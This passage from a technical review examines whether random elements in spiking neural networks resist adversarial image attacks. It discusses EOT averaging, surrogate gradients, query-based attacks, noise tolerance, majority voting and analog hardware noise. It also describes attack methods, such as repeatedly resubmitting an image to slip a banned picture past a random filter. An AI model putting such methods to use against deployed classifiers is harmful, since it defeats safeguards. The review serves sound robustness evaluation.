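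Even these figures do not reflect the strongest possible attack. In the supplement, a different surrogate setting raises the success rate against the CIFAR-10 network with AT from 88.44% to 89.30%. The success rate was also still rising slowly after 1,000 steps. An attack of 7 to 40 steps, as in the EOT tests of gates and noisy neurons, is therefore probably far from full strength.

### Poisson coding under a stronger attack

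Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite StoG but don't attack it, and neither their paper nor its supplement includes noisy neurons. The only random defence they attack is Poisson coding, on adversarially trained networks. Their attack used 50 steps and averaged over ten random draws at each step.

| Data | Coding | Clean accuracy | Success rate, ordinary surrogate with Auto-PGD | Highest success rate | Robust accuracy left |
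|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 78.69% | 75.38% | 88.44% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Poisson | 71.81% | 59.55% | 63.60% | 36.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Direct | 51.90% | 88.22% | 93.19% | 6.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | Poisson | 44.97% | 80.20% | 81.15% | 18.85% |

The Poisson-coded networks keep about three times as much accuracy as the directly coded ones. This is the best evidence so far that randomness can still help an SNN against an attacker who averages over it and uses better surrogates. If the success rates counted only images classified correctly before the attack, the CIFAR-10 accuracies would be 26.1% with Poisson coding and 9.1% with direct coding, still almost three to one (own calculation).

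An earlier paper, *Rate Coding or Direct Coding* (2022), found that Poisson coding raised accuracy under attack by up to about 20 points. It attributed the gain to the random spike generator having no derivative, which forced the attacker to approximate the gradient and made the attack ineffective. If that explanation is right, much of the protection is gradient obfuscation.

The newer results don't rule this out. On CIFAR-10, the improved methods raised the success rate by 13 points with direct coding but by only 4 with Poisson coding. The Poisson network may really have fewer harmful inputs for a better attack to find, or ten draws may have left so much noise in the gradient that a better surrogate made little difference.

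Some details suggest that noise remained in the gradients after averaging. SA-PGD improved the rate-based attacks by 3 to 4 points on the Poisson network but by only about one point or less on the directly coded one. This would be expected if ten draws per step were too few, because SA-PGD keeps a running total of past gradients and so averages over earlier draws too. The adaptive-sharpness surrogate, usually the strongest, also did worse than the older HART attack. It has to estimate each neuron's typical distance from its threshold, and random input makes that harder.

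Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't report the same attack with 1, 10 and 100 draws, which would distinguish between these explanations.

### Another group's results for TGO

Liu and colleagues included TGO in their October 2026 comparison of input codings. With plain training and direct coding on CIFAR-10, their WRN-16 network scored 0.18% under ten-step PGD. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had reported 6.14% for the same architecture and number of attack steps. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 89.00% and 88.79%.

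This isn't a clear failure to replicate, because Liu and colleagues ran the network for eight time steps instead of four and used the strongest of several surrogates. They also describe TGO only as a penalty on membrane potentials, so they may have left out the noisy neurons. The result does at least show that the penalty gives hardly any protection without adversarial training.

When they rounded pixel values at random, Auto-PGD was a weaker attack than PGD for every training method they tried. On VGG-11 with RAT, ten-step Auto-PGD left 43.41% accuracy and ten-step PGD left 30.22%, so testing with Auto-PGD alone would have overstated the protection. With direct coding, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 17.31% against 19.05% for PGD. Random changes in the loss probably disrupt Auto-PGD's step-size rule, as they seem to do with random leaks.

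The main EOT results for StoG come from Auto-PGD with only ten steps, so they could overstate its robustness for the same reason. This is less of a concern for TGO's results, because the second attack, a form of PGD, gave nearly the same accuracy after 40 steps.

There appears to be no independent EOT test of StoG, RSC or a complete TGO network with its noise switched on.

### Tests that are still missing

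The most obvious gap is the number of draws. Researchers working on non-spiking networks were already using many more in 2020, when *Learn2Perturb* averaged 80 draws at every PGD step and found that three noise-based defences kept between 48.65% and 53.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Stochastic Security* needed about 150 draws before its estimate of a random classifier's answer was stable enough to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

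Averaging over more draws doesn't always strengthen the attack. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain beyond ten draws. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, which suggests that single-draw gradients were already reliable. The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the network's gradients are, so a convincing test would keep adding draws, for example from 10 to 100 and then to 300, until accuracy stopped falling.

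The attack also needs a good surrogate and many more steps. Nobody appears to have combined EOT with the adaptive-sharpness surrogate against random gates or noisy neurons. Better surrogates halved the accuracy of AT and RAT networks without randomness, so they would probably lower the accuracy of StoG and TGO networks too. They might lower the baseline's accuracy just as much, so it is hard to predict how the gap between these networks and the baseline would change.

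According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), EOT's averaging over the network's randomness gives a better gradient at the current image but no information about the loss a short distance away. The paper also averages the loss over the region around the image, and finds that the two kinds of averaging work best together. Because a spiking network's output changes in jumps, the second kind could be especially useful for attacking one.

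A simpler check removes the randomness from the attacker's copy of the network. The 2019 paper on random switching included an attack that prepares images on a fixed version of the network and then tries them on the random one. For StoG, the attacker could replace each gate with its opening probability. The gradients would then have no gate noise, though the copy would behave somewhat differently from the real network.

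The third gap is the lack of tests with black-box attacks that repeatedly query the defended network. The tests of StoG and RSC used images prepared on another SNN, so they show only whether those images transfer. A query attack such as Square needs neither gradients nor a surrogate and avoids the errors that either can introduce, but the defence's randomness still makes each output noisy.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) combined Square with EOT to average out the randomness, sending each candidate image to the network between 1 and 100 times and averaging the outputs. The tests ran for up to 1,000 iterations on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence for non-spiking networks and about 70% of the time against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, partly because that defence uses a wider range of random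 values, so the attacker has to average over more queries.

At 100 queries per candidate, such an attack would need 100,000 queries per image. That may be too many for an outsider attacking a commercial service, but a researcher testing a network on their own computer has no such limit.

The gradient tests are also practical to run. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 steps of their attack on 256 CIFAR-10 images in 15.4 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, an attack with 1,000 steps and 100 draws per step would take about 17 hours for 1,000 test images, or about a week for all 10,000 (own calculation).

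## What do random defences do against ordinary noise, and what do they cost?

Most disturbances that reach a working network are accidents, such as faulty camera pixels or electrical interference. Accidental noise is an easier test than an attack because it isn't chosen to do harm, so its effects mostly cancel out. If the loss is linear and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image matter equally, moving each value up or down at random by 8/255 typically changes the loss by only about 2% as much as an attack of the same size (own calculation). A network can therefore cope well with accidental noise and still be easy to fool with an attack.

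### Flipped spikes and missing events

Ma and colleagues tested their noisy networks on CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images. In one test, they randomly flipped the outputs of neurons throughout the network, turning spikes into silence and silence into spikes with the same set probability. The table shows accuracy at different flip rates. tdBN and TET are two methods of training SNNs.

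| Network | Neurons | No flips | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-19 | Ordinary | 71.74% | 69.73% | 63.91% | 53.60% | 40.32% |
| ResNet-19 | Noisy | 74.30% | 72.88% | 70.44% | 67.27% | 58.99% |
| VGG, tdBN | Ordinary | 75.51% | 74.09% | 70.61% | 63.19% | 50.74% |
| VGG, tdBN | Noisy | 76.97% | 76.16% | 73.38% | 68.77% | 55.64% |
| VGG, TET | Ordinary | 78.26% | 76.41% | 72.60% | 66.46% | 56.06% |
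| VGG, TET | Noisy | 79.52% | 78.28% | 76.32% | 71.54% | 62.48% |

The noisy ResNet-19 leads by 3.2 points at a flip rate of 1% and by 18.7 points at 4%. Ma and colleagues give these leads as 4.5% and 46.3%, which are relative improvements. The lead at 4% is the least certain figure because the noisy network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs. The two VGG networks gained only 5 to 6 points at that flip rate.

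Part of each lead was already present when no spikes were flipped. The dataset has only 9,000 training recordings, and Ma and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the network from memorising them.

This test suits noisy neurons particularly well. Assuming 10% of neurons fire at a given step, for every 100 real spikes a flip rate of 4% removes 4 and adds 36 false ones (own calculation). Noise on the membrane potential also causes false spikes, so the noisy networks were exposed to a similar disturbance throughout training.

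Noise in the neurons helps a little when events are dropped from the camera's recording. The noisy networks were more accurate in 10 of the 12 comparisons and trailed by a point or less in the other two. At the mildest setting, a drop probability of 0.05, they led by 3.8 to 5.6 points. But noise can't replace the missing information, and at a drop probability of 0.25, accuracy was between 18% and 30% for all the networks, with or without noise.

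### Gates that follow the input

In the dynamic gated neuron, the non-random design from *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, the "gate" is a leak that changes with the incoming spikes:

λ(t) = φ(1 − g − Σᵢ Cᵢ Dᵢ(t))

Here λ is the decay factor and g is a fixed leak. Dᵢ is a fading record of recent spikes at input i, and Cᵢ is a learned weight. The function φ keeps the result within bounds. If every Cᵢ is positive, a burst of input makes the neuron's old potential decay faster.

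Bai, Wang and Yu, who developed the neuron, trained networks only on clean speech and then tested them with added noise. Either each input position had a 0.6% chance of gaining a false spike, or each real spike had a 30% chance of being deleted. TIDIGITS contains spoken digits, and SHD contains them in English and German. A recurrent network also feeds its spikes back into itself.

| Data and network | Neuron | Clean | Spikes added | Spikes removed |
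|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDIGITS, feedforward | LIF | 97.02% | 46.83% | 93.70% |
| TIDIGITS, feedforward | Dynamic gated | 98.59% | 95.34% | 93.70% |
| SHD, feedforward | LIF | 77.30% | 29.93% | 56.32% |
| SHD, feedforward | Dynamic gated | 85.18% | 59.46% | 64.05% |
| SHD, recurrent | LIF | 75.77% | 9.24% | 57.44% |
| SHD, recurrent | Dynamic gated | 87.78% | 78.97% | 61.91% |

The TIDIGITS recordings have 500 input channels, so the added noise amounts to about three false spikes per time step (own calculation). This noise halves the accuracy of the LIF network but lowers that of the gated one by only three points. The gates help much less when spikes are missing. On TIDIGITS the two feedforward networks tie, and on SHD an LSTM, a standard non-spiking network with gates, beats the recurrent gated SNN with 64.58%.

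Most of the gain comes from the input-driven part of the leak. With only the fixed leak, the feedforward TIDIGITS network is an ordinary LIF network and scores 46.83% with added spikes. With only the input-driven part it scores 86.40%, and with both it scores 95.34%.

Bai, Wang and Yu explain the effect with a formula for how much input noise makes the potential fluctuate. A noisy burst raises both the neuron's input and its leak, and the two partly cancel. In an invented example, a neuron has one input of strength 1, noise of 0.2, an input weight of 1, a fixed leak of 0.5 and a gate weight of 0.5. The gate reduces the fluctuation from 0.20 to 0.07, but it also halves the average potential, from 2 to 1. Relative to the signal, the noise falls only from 10% to 7% (own calculation). Looking only at the fluctuation therefore overstates the benefit.

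The comparison has some weaknesses. Bai, Wang and Yu used the best of three training runs for the gated network, and they acknowledge that their shared settings may not have suited the other models. They also give two different accuracies, 78.12% and 95.43%, for the same feedforward network with spikes both added and removed. These weaknesses probably don't explain a gap of almost 50 points.

These results can't be ranked against those of Ma and colleagues because the data and the noise differ. They do show that an SNN without random parts can gain a lot of resistance to accidental noise, and the gated network always produces the same output for the same input.

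### How much noise to add

Anyone who uses random neurons has to choose a noise level. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy was highest with moderate noise and hardly changed between standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. They used 0.3 for most datasets and 0.2 for CIFAR10-DVS.

That range is surprisingly wide. A neuron with a threshold of 1 and a potential of 0.60 should stay silent, but it fires 2% of the time at a noise level of 0.2 and 21% of the time at 0.5 (own calculation). A network can evidently learn to work with many false spikes if it is trained with them.

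However, Ma and colleagues chose this range by measuring accuracy without an attack. The level that gives the most protection may be higher, as it was for Gaussian noise on the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a higher level in TGO. Finding the best compromise between accuracy and protection means training a network at each candidate level and attacking each one thoroughly, since a weak attack would make the level with the noisiest gradients look better than it is.

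### Training time and energy

Noise adds little to the training time. Ma and colleagues needed about 183 minutes to train a CIFARNet on CIFAR-10 without noise and 194 minutes with it, an increase of 6%. Most of the extra time was spent drawing random numbers, which their software was not optimised to do. Adversarial training adds much more time, but random gates and noisy neurons give little protection without it. Even a one-step attack on every batch needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network, which roughly doubles the work (own estimate).

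Random gates can save energy when the network is in use, because a blocked spike triggers no additions in the next layer. In a VGG-11 network whose gates were open 52% of the time on average, Ding, Yu and colleagues counted 30% fewer spike operations (a factor of 1.43). If closing the gates 48% of the time had changed nothing else, the count would have fallen by 48% (a factor of 1.92, own calculation). The saving may have been smaller because neurons fired more often, compensating for lost spikes, or because the busiest neurons' gates stayed open.

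Ding, Yu and colleagues estimated energy from this count rather than measuring it on a chip. The count leaves out generating the random numbers, which also takes energy. A chip could save some of that energy by drawing a gate only when its neuron fires, since the gate of a silent neuron has no effect. This wouldn't work for noisy LIF neurons, because the noise could make any of them fire, including those the chip would otherwise skip.

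### Answers that change from run to run

A random network can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Ma and colleagues ran their networks repeatedly on the same inputs and found that the outputs were less stable for inputs that made the neurons' firing rates vary more. They don't report how often the predicted class changed.

The variation matters most when an attacker can keep submitting the same image until the network makes a mistake. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attack needs no gradients and suits situations where repeated attempts are easy and carry little risk, such as getting a banned picture past an automatic filter.

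Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the problem. The table shows the chance that at least one of ten such votes is wrong if every wrong run gives the same wrong class (own calculation).

| Runs per answer | Image misread in 10% of runs | Image misread in 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 94% |
| 101 | Almost 0% | 19% |

Eleven runs are plenty for the first image, but the second is still at risk even with 101. An attacker will often produce images like the second, because an attack that narrowly fails leaves the network close to undecided.

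Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided the results into groups and treated each group as one vote. As the number of tries grew, random votes became less reliable than votes that reused one fixed set of noise patterns, even when each vote used 100 copies.

Voting over several runs also multiplies the computation. The StoG network uses 30% fewer spike operations per run than the network it was compared with, but two runs need 40% more operations than a single run of that network, and eleven runs need almost eight times as many (own calculation).

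Fixing the random numbers once and reusing them for every image makes a model give the same answer whenever it sees the same image, without extra computation. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, randomized smoothing remained about as robust with this change. But the fixed version loses its certificate of robustness, because an attacker could tailor an image to the known noise patterns. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it.

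### Randomness in the hardware

According to Ma and colleagues, noisy neurons would be practical on IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi neuromorphic chips because these have built-in pseudorandom number generators or adjustable random noise. They ran their experiments on ordinary graphics processors, however. A pseudorandom generator calculates its numbers from a starting value, so an attacker who learned that value and the generator's design could predict every number.

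Analog chips have physical noise as well. Many designs store the network's weights in memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. In one common type, metal ions form a thin conducting thread, which differs a little each time it forms. The review *Memristor-Based Spiking Neuromorphic Systems Toward Brain-Inspired Perception and Computing* describes how engineers can use this variation to generate random numbers or build neurons that fire probabilistically.

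The most direct test of whether such noise resists attacks used an ordinary network rather than an SNN. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), Lammie, Büchel and colleagues at IBM ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on a chip with phase-change memory, which stores each weight as the conductance of tiny pieces of material. They attacked it with PGD, Square and OnePixel, which changes a single pixel. All three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on a digital accelerator or in software. The chip's clean accuracy was 84.31%, about four points below the software version's.

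Not all of this protection came from randomness. The network had been retrained with noise on its weights to prepare it for the chip, and this retraining alone made it more robust in software. A digital accelerator with coarsely rounded weights and no randomness was even more robust.

Lammie and colleagues then used simulations to compare different kinds of noise, adjusting each to cause the same loss of clean accuracy. Noise that changed during use protected the network no better than noise fixed when the weights were written. Noise added to a layer's output protected it better than noise on the weights. In an SNN, a layer's output before firing is the input to the membrane potential, so output noise resembles the noise in a noisy LIF neuron.

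Lammie and colleagues also considered an attacker with full access to the chip, who measures the signals entering and leaving each layer, estimates the chip's actual weights, and calculates gradients on a digital copy. These attacks worked better than those prepared on a general model of the chip, but not as well as attacks on the digital accelerator. The resulting images are specific to one chip, because every chip has its own errors. The researchers expect the protection to shrink as engineers make the devices more precise.

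There appears to be no published test of whether the physical noise in a spiking chip protects it against altered images. Research on spiking hardware in 2026 has mostly addressed other questions. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) simulated a chip design with 200 random sets of manufacturing variations and found that it still did its job, but this tested accidental noise, not an attack. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) studies a privacy attack that tries to recover information about the training data. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that even attacks that cause hardware faults have rarely been demonstrated directly on manufactured neuromorphic chips.
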